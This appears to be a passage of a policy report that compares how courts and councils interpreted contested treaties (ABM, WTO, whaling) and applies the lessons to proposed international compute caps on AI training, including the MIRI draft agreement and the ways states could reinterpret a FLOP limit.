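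Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice on 31 May 2010. It could do so because both countries had separately accepted the court's general jurisdiction. Japan argued that whaling under Article VIII fell wholly outside the rest of the convention and that the judges had no power to assess its permits, according to the American Society of International Law's *Australia v. Japan*. New Zealand, which intervened in the case, called Article VIII a limited exception to the ban.

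In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled unanimously that it had jurisdiction, and by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's permits fell outside Article VIII. The Court asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in view of its stated aims. It considered four criteria for "scientific research" that Australia proposed, but did not adopt them or define the term itself. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* quotes the Court as accepting that the work could "broadly be characterized as scientific research". But Japan could not justify its sample sizes, and it had not changed the research design even though its crews caught far fewer whales than planned. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's aims.

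The judges also applied the rule that a later agreement on a treaty's meaning counts only if every party accepts it. Australia relied on Commission resolutions that favoured research methods which do not kill whales. The judges said these did not establish an agreed reading of Article VIII, because Japan and some other members had not supported them. Japan's objection protected it from a new reading by the majority, even though it lost the case on other grounds.

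### From a new permit to an exit

The court ordered Japan to revoke its existing JARPA II permits and grant no more under that programme (Koh, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014). Japan said on the day of the ruling that it would comply (UK Human Rights Blog, *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program*, 2014). It killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In late 2015 it began a different programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, well under half the old target.

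Japan could do this without openly defying the court, because the judges had ruled against one programme without defining the research that Article VIII allows. The new programme might still have failed their test of reasonableness, but Australia could not take that question back to the court. In October 2015, after losing the case, Japan had excluded disputes about marine living resources from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. China had opted out under UNCLOS before anyone sued it.

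In September 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 to reject a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan announced its withdrawal that December and resumed commercial hunting on 1 July 2019, in its own waters. Yiallourides's *Understanding Japan's Resumption of Commercial Whaling under International Law* gives the first catch limits as 171 minke, 187 Bryde's and 25 sei whales. The Antarctic hunt, which Australia had sued to stop, ended only when Japan left the treaty on which the suit was based.

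### Comparing the outcomes

| Disputed question | Legal meaning | Acceptance by other states | Conduct of the strong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new missile defences | Narrow interpretation lasted as long as the treaty | Soviet Union and allies rejected the broad one | Kept to the narrow one, then left |
| Zeroing | Appellate Body banned it, and critics say it added an obligation | Many exporting countries welcomed the ban | Largely complied, then blocked appointments |
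| Trade and national security | Panels said they could review it, with no working appeal | Divided | Kept and raised its tariffs |
| Scientific whaling permits | One programme unlawful, "scientific research" still undefined | Divided between supporters and opponents of whaling | Paused, hunted fewer whales, then left |

The ABM Treaty had the weakest dispute body, but its original meaning survived best. This suggests a court is not necessary to protect a rule, although the comparison is far from fair. Under the ABM Treaty, only two states had to agree, each could threaten the other with an arms race, and the technology the broad interpretation would have permitted did not yet work. Most of these conditions were missing in trade, where more than 100 governments disagreed over rules that affected business every day.

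The timing of the American and Japanese withdrawals gives only limited support to the idea that a state will leave a treaty if it cannot reinterpret it. The United States left the ABM Treaty more than eight years after it gave up the broad interpretation, under a president who faced different threats. Japan left the whaling convention more than four years after the whaling judgment and three months after losing a vote in the Commission. Its main complaint was that the Commission would not permit commercial whaling even where stocks were plentiful, and winning in court would not have changed that.

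Alter and Madsen (2021) argue in *Beyond Backlash* that international courts seldom provoke a broad political attack, even when they rule on questions that divide whole societies. One reason is that national officials usually work out what a ruling requires. They can look for a compromise that respects the ruling but gives its opponents something, which is easier than winning support for changing the law or the court's powers. Japan's smaller research programme was such a compromise, at least for a few years.

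Their reasoning can fail when one state can block the appointment of judges. Any WTO member could do this, so the United States was able to weaken the Appellate Body without winning other members' support, even though more than 100 governments wanted appeals to continue. A tribunal's ability to resist a strong state may therefore depend less on how binding its rulings are than on who can block the appointment of its judges.

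### When disputes over a rule weaken it

Researchers have also compared contested rules across fields. They usually call these rules "norms", meaning shared standards of appropriate conduct, and call disputes over them "contestation". In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) examined four contemporary cases: the ban on torture, the ban on commercial whaling, the International Criminal Court's duty to prosecute, and the "responsibility to protect" (international action to protect people from atrocities). They also examined two historical cases, privateering (attacks on enemy shipping by government-licensed private vessels) and the transatlantic slave trade. They gathered what governments and others had said about each norm and coded the arguments.

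Their central distinction comes from an earlier working paper on the whaling ban and the responsibility to protect, *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013). The paper separates arguments about how a norm applies to a situation from arguments about whether anyone should be bound by it at all. The claim that lasers fall outside Article V of the ABM Treaty is about application, while the claim that the treaty is a relic of the Cold War is about validity.

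Zimmermann and colleagues found that norms tend to stay robust when challengers dispute only their application, provided the dispute does not become permanent. Norms are likely to weaken when challengers reject their core claims. This finding suggests that reinterpretation is often less dangerous to a rule than it looks, because a state that argues over the meaning of "catch" still accepts that there is a limit. The earlier paper adds that disputes over application usually make a norm more specific. But the more specific norm may not mean what its drafters wanted. If everyone eventually agreed that discarded fish do not count toward the catch limit, the limit would be clear and widely accepted but much weaker.

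The finding may also be circular, since a norm whose core claim many states reject is already weaker in one sense. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann reduce this problem by defining stability separately. They call a norm stable if states still describe violations as violations and mostly comply. The arguments are also hard to sort in practice. In the same whaling lawsuit, Japan both defended its permits as lawful research and denied that the ban had a scientific basis.

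Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concluded in December 2013 that the whaling dispute was shifting from how the rule applied to whether it was valid. The court's judgment came in March 2014, so it could not have started that shift, though it may have sped it up. By this account, Japan was already turning against the rule itself, and a tribunal that interprets a rule can do little once a state no longer accepts it.

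In the four contemporary cases, challengers went on to attack the rules' validity because they saw the institutions' procedures as unfair, while in the two historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered instead. If that holds more widely, a tribunal could protect or endanger a rule, depending on whether the losing side thinks it had a fair hearing. The American campaign against the Appellate Body, which is not one of the six cases, similarly moved from complaints about particular rulings to complaints about the judges' conduct. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and the difference between the two groups could reflect the period, the subject or the choice of cases.

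In the later article *Contestation from Within*, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) compare African opposition to the International Criminal Court with the American challenge to the torture ban. African criticism grew more radical and spread to the wider system of international criminal justice, whereas the American challenge did not spread. They attribute the difference mainly to the court's setting, which is much more hierarchical than that of the committees that oversee human rights treaties. This suggests that a more powerful dispute body does not always protect a rule better. Hierarchy explains the WTO case less well, since the state that attacked the judges there was the most powerful member.

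### Which readings last

Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, divides each interpretation into a *frame*, the rule a government relies on, and a *claim*, the action that supposedly follows from it. A dispute can end with states agreeing on both the rule and the action (clarification), only the rule (recognition), only the action (neglect), or neither (impasse). Norland's argument over "catch" would be a case of recognition, because everyone accepts that the cod limit is the relevant rule. Stimmer finds that agreement on the rule makes an outcome more stable and narrows the remaining dispute.

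Her cases all concern security: the contested statehood of Kosovo and of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, the 2011 no-fly zone over Libya, the South China Sea, the 2003 Iraq war, UN sanctions on individuals, self-defence against terrorists, and the torture ban. She chose well-established, binding rules, reasoning that states feel more pressure to apply them. In many cases she focuses on the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

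In *Persistence of Alternate Endings*, the chapter on why some interpretations last, Stimmer (2025) reports that referring a dispute to a court or another outside body did not clarify the rule in any of her cases, though it sometimes made the disagreement easier to tolerate. She suggests that governments thought accepting an unwanted ruling on security would harm them too much, and notes that such referrals have resolved disputes more often in other fields, such as trade.

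States that delegate to an outside body want experts whose opinion will carry weight, but they also want to control the result, and visible control destroys the experts' credibility. China tried and failed to discredit the South China Sea arbitrators, who were among the leading specialists in the field. According to Stimmer, China has since engaged more with the content of the award. She also finds that clear conclusions, like those of the award, help an outside body win supporters, whereas the UN weapons inspectors' mixed messages about Iraq did not dispel doubts about inspection.

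The reactions of allies and voters at home often mattered more than a ruling. Pressure from both helped make the United States abandon its narrow readings of the torture ban after 2001. European allies and the Senate also opposed the broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty. Stimmer argues that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism fairly easily but loses more when its friends object. If so, a rising state with few close friends among a treaty's defenders will face less of this pressure.

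One of Stimmer's cases is a strong state's successful reinterpretation of self-defence. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya in response to an attack on Americans in Berlin and called it self-defence. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their airspace. After the attacks of September 2001, most governments accepted that self-defence could extend to states that actively support or willingly harbour terrorist groups. No court had approved the change. Stimmer attributes it to a new sense of shared threat, which made the wider reading look like a solution to a common problem.

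A simple contest between law and power doesn't easily explain this result, because the United States was already very powerful in 1986, when it failed to persuade even close allies. The result also suggests that if judges had rejected the American reading in the 1980s, governments that wanted the wider right in 2001 might still have adopted it, though they would have had to justify departing from the judgment.

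Stimmer has less evidence about courts than her number of cases suggests, because only a few of the disputes involved judges. The other outside bodies include weapons inspectors and an ombudsperson for people under sanctions. She also studied only security disputes, the field in which governments are least willing to accept a ruling. Her finding that delegation never produced clarification is therefore best read as a finding about security rules.

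## Who would decide what AI rules mean under existing and proposed agreements

A cap on training runs would be a security rule, at least for the governments most able to exceed it. In Stimmer's cases, governments were especially unwilling to accept an outsider's interpretation of security rules. No international agreement has yet tested this for AI. In late 2026, the European Union's AI Act was the only set of rules shared by several countries that combined a compute threshold with a court, and it does not apply to military systems. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit training worldwide, but these drafts mostly leave interpretation to governments or technical agencies.

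### What already exists

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to come into force.

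Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention promise in broad terms to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention contains no compute threshold. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Under Article 29, parties settle disagreements about the convention's meaning by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all parties. The Conference can recommend an interpretation, but no party can take another to court without its consent. The European Court of Human Rights has no power to apply the AI convention, although people can still complain to it that a government's use of AI has violated the older European Convention on Human Rights.

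The AI Act is binding law in all 27 EU countries. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it may still train and sell the model. The Commission can change the threshold under Article 51 as technology improves. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months.

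The Commission also enforces these rules and can fine developers, who can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained how it interprets the rules on general-purpose models and acknowledged that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission controls the threshold, however. The court could reject a developer's argument that part of its computation was not "training", but it could not raise the threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, even if it thought the current one too strict.

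The EU AI Act is much better protected against reinterpretation than any international AI agreement, but that protection depends on courts that developed alongside European integration. American and Chinese companies must follow the Act when they sell in the EU, but their governments have made no commitments under it. The Act also doesn't cover models built only for military use, even within Europe.

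After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As announced, the dialogue is informal and sets no limit on training that would need interpreting. If it led to a treaty, the record of the talks would be only a supplementary guide to the treaty's meaning.

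Four days after that announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It is not a treaty, because companies cannot make treaties and no other government signed it.

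| Instrument | Legal force | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding throughout the EU | The Commission at first, the Court of Justice finally |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it, once it is in force | The parties, with nonbinding recommendations from their Conference |
| US–China dialogue | No binding limits announced | The two governments |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies and their auditors, under a presidential appointee |

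### A limit that cannot stay the same

Proposals for a binding limit differ widely in where they set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. These four would prohibit training runs above levels ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Three of them would also require licences or monitoring at a lower level, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. On 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 28 hours at full speed, and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> would take more than three years.

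Proposed limits can change a lot, even when the same person writes them. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By 2025, a plan he co-wrote had put the ban at 10<sup>27</sup>. Scholefield and her co-authors describe an earlier proposal by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

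Norland's neighbours could leave their limit at 10,000 tonnes for thirty years because a tonne is always the same amount of cod. But a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable AI model each year as developers find better training methods. According to one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three a year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could achieve what now takes about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A treaty that kept the same FLOP limit would therefore become weaker without anyone reinterpreting it.

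Nearly all the proposals therefore provide for revision, and two researchers quoted by Scholefield and her co-authors suggest revisions as often as "every couple of months". But whoever can lower a threshold to keep up with better methods may also be able to raise it or redefine what it covers. A state that became capable later would then have little need to reinterpret the treaty if it could influence the body that rewrites it.

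### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles with commentary. "Artificial superintelligence" means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues describe the text as an illustration and its numbers as guesses, and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

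The draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need advance approval and may use only methods on an approved list. By mid-2025, leading developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level.

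Under Article II, a developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state that exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore could not argue, as Japan did for its whaling, that its purpose was scientific, even if it said it was only trying to cure cancer.

However, it could ask for an exemption. Article IV allows exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", including some above the threshold for the normal ban. Deciding which activities belong in these categories may matter as much as setting the threshold.

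### Who could change the definitions

An Executive Council and an expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the agreement. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and could later admit others. It would appoint a Director-General to head the technical body for four years and could recall that person. The council would act only by consensus, and each of its members could veto the technical body's decisions.

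Several articles divide up the power to change definitions.

- Under Article III, the technical body proposes changes to technical definitions and inspection methods. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
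- Article VIII covers research that could make powerful AI cheaper to train. A division of the technical body interprets which research counts, separates controlled from prohibited work, and can move the boundary. Every party has a representative there, but either council member can veto the result.
- Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained within the limits. The results show whether the thresholds need revision but do not change them.

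The draft is unclear about what happens if the council does not act on a proposed change. In Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, while in Article IV it "may modify" the thresholds by the Article III process. An ordinary change could therefore take effect unless somebody vetoes it, or only once the council approves it. Only the council could choose between these readings. The first gives the experts considerable power, while the second lets either Washington or Beijing block changes to a definition by withholding its vote.

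Only the council can change the main text of the MIRI agreement. It circulates a proposed amendment to all parties, but under Article XIV the amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees. Other parties may make recommendations, which the council can ignore. A state that joined would therefore accept in advance any amendment the United States and China later agreed on. Under UNCLOS, by contrast, a state that refuses to ratify an amendment to the navigation rules keeps the old terms.

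### Thirty-six hours, five days and then the council

Under Article XI's dispute procedure, a party that suspects a violation, or finds a situation ambiguous, notifies the other state, the Director-General and the council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this doesn't settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the council to help decide it and can request a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The council can call for documents and closed technical meetings. If it finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend action by other states.

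The two states in the dispute have deadlines, but the council does not. Five days may also be too long to give the accused state to answer, because it could finish a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 10,000 chips before it had to acknowledge a complaint about that run. The draft relies on monitoring to prevent this. At declared facilities, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve a medium-sized run in writing before it starts, and the technical body can order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

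Undeclared facilities are a harder problem, and the council's consensus rule is a weakness in dealing with them. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to step aside. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, it would apparently need China's vote to send inspectors, and it could likewise block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected state must also approve the members of the inspection team, whether or not it sits on the council.

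The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China run their own verification through their intelligence agencies. The technical body would also have to pass on everything it learned. If an inspection were blocked, the accuser would therefore still have some information, and the refusal itself would look suspicious. But the accuser would have no inspection report or council finding to show other governments, only its own evidence.

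### What the draft borrows from the chemical weapons treaty

Scher and his co-authors modelled these procedures on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. The convention gives a state up to 10 days to answer a request for clarification, and they halved that limit because AI develops quickly. They also adopted its challenge inspections and its council's role in settling disputes and recommending sanctions.

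The MIRI draft differs from its model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, on the most important point, which is who can stop an inspection. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection needs unanimous agreement to start, so a single member can stop it. The convention's stronger rule is largely untested, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

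On other important questions, the chemical weapons council can decide by a two-thirds majority, so a powerful state can be outvoted. In April 2021 the convention's full membership voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Russia opposed the decision but could not veto it. The convention also lets two parties refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree. The MIRI draft has no such clause, though one that required the accused state's consent would add little.

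### Protective action by individual states

Article XII goes further than most arms control treaties. If a state has credible evidence that anyone is breaching the agreement's main limits by developing superintelligence, or is about to, it may take "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state should first try sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons for acting, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

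No one has to authorise the action beforehand, so the attacking state decides for itself, at least at first, what the treaty means and whether another country has broken it. The council reviews the action later, but a finding against the United States or China would again seem to need that country's vote.

The article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not obviously an armed attack. Scher and his colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting first, but that reading of Article 51 is contested. States that agreed to the draft could not contract out of the Charter, because it prevails over their other treaties, and a treaty that permitted aggression would conflict with a peremptory norm. A country outside the agreement would not have consented to its terms.

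The drafters answer that governments will act in their own defence whatever a treaty provides, so clear conditions are better than silence. They may be right about how governments behave, but the threat of an attack would probably deter a weak state much more than a nuclear-armed one, which, unlike the weak state, can veto the council's findings.

### An earlier cap and a conditional treaty

Miotti's 2023 draft is shorter and leaves more to interpretation. Parties would prohibit AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>. They would also prohibit human-level AI and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems of any size, but there is no agreed test for recognising such systems. Until the parties created an international agency, each government would presumably apply these terms to its own developers.

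The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The draft does not specify how the parties would change the thresholds, and it has no article on amendment. If a change counted as an amendment under the Vienna Convention's default rules, it would not bind a party that refused it, so neighbouring countries could have different limits. The future agency would take over adjusting the thresholds and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

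Miotti's proposed treaty would require states in a dispute to consult each other and settle it by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. This closely resembles the Council of Europe's clause. A state that preferred its own reading could keep negotiating indefinitely. The treaty would come into force after only two ratifications. Its texts in six languages would be equally authoritative, so lawyers would have more wording to compare in a dispute.

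Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, which would stop training only when a model appeared too dangerous. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, would set and revise the threshold for oversight and decide how to measure whether a model exceeds it. Above the threshold, the institutes would evaluate models during development, and accredited private firms could audit a company's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause.

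This lets people who understand the technology interpret the rules. But the institutes belong to national governments. Scholefield and her co-authors report that some institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and therefore expect institutes to recognise one another's results. They do not explain whose judgment would prevail if an American institute approved an American model and a foreign one considered it too dangerous. China had no single official institute in early 2025, though researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

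The tests are also immature. Britain's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. "Unacceptable risk" would therefore leave much more room for disagreement, honest or dishonest, than a threshold set in FLOP.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approval needed above 10<sup>22</sup> | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, regulation above 10<sup>21</sup> | Safety institutes choose it, with audits above it |
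| Interpreter | Technical body, subject to a veto by any council member | Each state at first, later an agency | Safety institutes |
| Adjudicator | Executive Council, by consensus | None, unless the disputing states agree on one | Not specified |
| Amendment | Executive Council, by consensus | Not specified | Not specified |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, with removal of large chip clusters | 6 months' notice | Not specified |

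*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest data centre construction has taken so far.

### Why the drafters chose a council

Scher and his co-authors give political reasons for their council. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and neither is likely to join one that overrides its security interests. A small council can also revise the rules faster than a conference of 100 governments. If the two countries verify each other directly, each gets the assurance it wants and gives up as little autonomy as possible. The drafters also expect numerical caps to prevent many of the disputes that vaguer wording would cause, leaving less for a court to decide.

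Speed is the best of these reasons. Cases at the International Court of Justice usually take years. Even the sea tribunal's emergency order on the *Arctic Sunrise* took about a month, far too slow to stop a training run that takes a day or two. But the council might be too slow as well. Stopping a run is a job for inspectors with power over the chips. A treaty could give them that power and let judges decide later whether the inspectors had read the rule correctly.

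The objection that powerful states won't accept a court that can rule against them is harder to answer. The United States left the WTO's Appellate Body without members after losing cases there over matters much less sensitive than military technology. A court that could rule against the United States or China on AI might never be created, or might soon lose its judges.

The proposed council closely resembles the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, which also needed both rivals to agree and could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Requiring consensus protects the written text well, since neither China nor the United States could raise the threshold without the other's consent. It gives much less protection to how the text is applied, because either country can also block a finding that it has broken the agreement.

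States outside the council would be in the opposite position. Suppose Norland joined while it had few chips, later built large data centres, and claimed that its biggest runs fell under the exemption for medical technology. The technical body could reject the claim, and the council could order Norland to give up its hardware. Norland would have no vote and no court to appeal to. It would remain bound by the original rule as long as the United States and China agreed.

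Norland might foresee this and refuse to join. The draft would discourage refusal by denying outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them. Ikenberry argues that a rising state will not want to lose benefits of this kind. But if Norland became important enough, the council might have to offer it a seat to keep it in the agreement. Norland would then gain a veto over findings against itself just as its reading of the rules began to matter.

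A council is also less likely than the South China Sea tribunal to produce a reasoned ruling that distant governments can endorse. The MIRI council would be a political body that got much of its evidence from intelligence agencies, and Article XI doesn't require it to publish reasons. Even when it reached the right answer, other states would have little to cite the next time someone made the same argument.

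Much of the other research does not address these problems. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into its rules, its institutions and its technical means of verification, and study only the technical means. They explicitly leave dispute resolution between signatories to future work.

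## How limits on compute and training runs could be reinterpreted and enforced

Suppose a treaty contains the rule "no training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP", and one member builds a model in three steps. It uses 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for initial training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. It uses 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for later training, which makes the model better at particular tasks, and 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to have an older model write some of the training data.

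The state counts only the initial training and reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 20 percent below the limit. Its rivals count all three steps and get 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, 50 percent above it. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about what "training run" covers. The state has to win the argument about both extra steps, because adding either one takes it over the limit.

### What counts toward the total

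The ordinary meaning of "training run" fits one continuous computation at least as well as everything a developer does to a model. The treaty's purpose supports the rivals' broader reading, because if the parties wanted to prevent very capable models, it hardly matters at which stage the developer adds the capability. Data generation is harder to count as part of a training run, because it doesn't change the new model until the developer trains on the results.

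Existing rules differ in what they count as training computation. The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble includes fine-tuning (a form of later training) and generating artificial data, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains. The European Commission's guidelines do the same, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A 2023 American executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

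Scher and colleagues define a training run in their draft treaty as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Later training therefore counts, but generating data apparently doesn't. They also define later training as a separate training run, so the state in the example could claim two runs of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, each below 10<sup>25</sup>. Their draft largely closes this gap by limiting later training to a tenth of the main limit, but the one-line rule has no such limit.

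Even "FLOP" needs a definition. Chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a state might argue that an operation on 8-bit numbers should count as only half of one on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Estimating compute adds more uncertainty. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A developer can base its estimate on the chips it used or on the structure of the model. With that margin, a reported 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> could be 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the limit. A ban would need a rule on whether to treat such a training run as over the limit.

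Other disputes could arise from the same short rule or from the usual promise to control activities within a state's jurisdiction.

| Point in dispute | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| One run or several | Each computation that starts and stops separately | All the training behind one model |
| Training or use | Only work that changes the model's parameters | Also running a finished model for longer to get better answers |
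| Civilian or military | Civilian runs only | Every run, whoever orders it |
| Whose jurisdiction | Runs on chips in the state's territory | Also runs that its companies control abroad |

Splitting runs is probably the easiest way around the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a calculation that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as 58 runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each. A related EU legal test applies when one company modifies another's model. The second company normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If a treaty borrowed that test to decide which later steps count toward the limit, a state could keep each step just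 under a third of the original compute.

A treaty could also ban too much. Under the EU guidelines, the compute counted for a small model distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate it) includes the larger model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under a ban, that rule would outlaw even a tiny model distilled from one trained above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before the treaty existed.

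The example rule has no military exception, so read literally, it covers armed forces. A government could still argue that states expect AI rules to cover only civilian uses unless the text says otherwise, citing the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, which both leave out defence. Governments could also dispute jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. They worded their research ban so that each of the three governments must stop its part of the work. Under a vaguer text, each could claim that the training run belonged to another country.

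### How a fixed number drifts

Even if every state read the rule the same way, better training methods would weaken it. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run at the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP will achieve in three years what would take 27 times as much compute today. To keep the most capable permitted model at the same level, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

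Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates of efficiency gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several, including a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. That study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell about 2.7-fold a year. Another estimate, based on the falling price of running openly available models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, is 3.22-fold a year (90 percent interval 1.54 to 6.75). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of threefold to 60-fold.

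| Estimate | Improvement per year | Improvement after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 20-fold |
| Price of running models | 3.2-fold | 33-fold |
| Modern models | 6-fold | 216-fold |
| Barnett's range | 3-fold to 60-fold | 27-fold to 216,000-fold |

The figures above measure how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes this from how much more capability the same compute yields. If a treaty fixes the amount of compute, the second measure is needed to show how capable the permitted models have become.

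Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If a treaty lowered its limit each year by the average rate of progress, another such change could leave the limit far too loose. The paper also finds that the gains depended heavily on scale. It estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, but perhaps only 20-fold for very small runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

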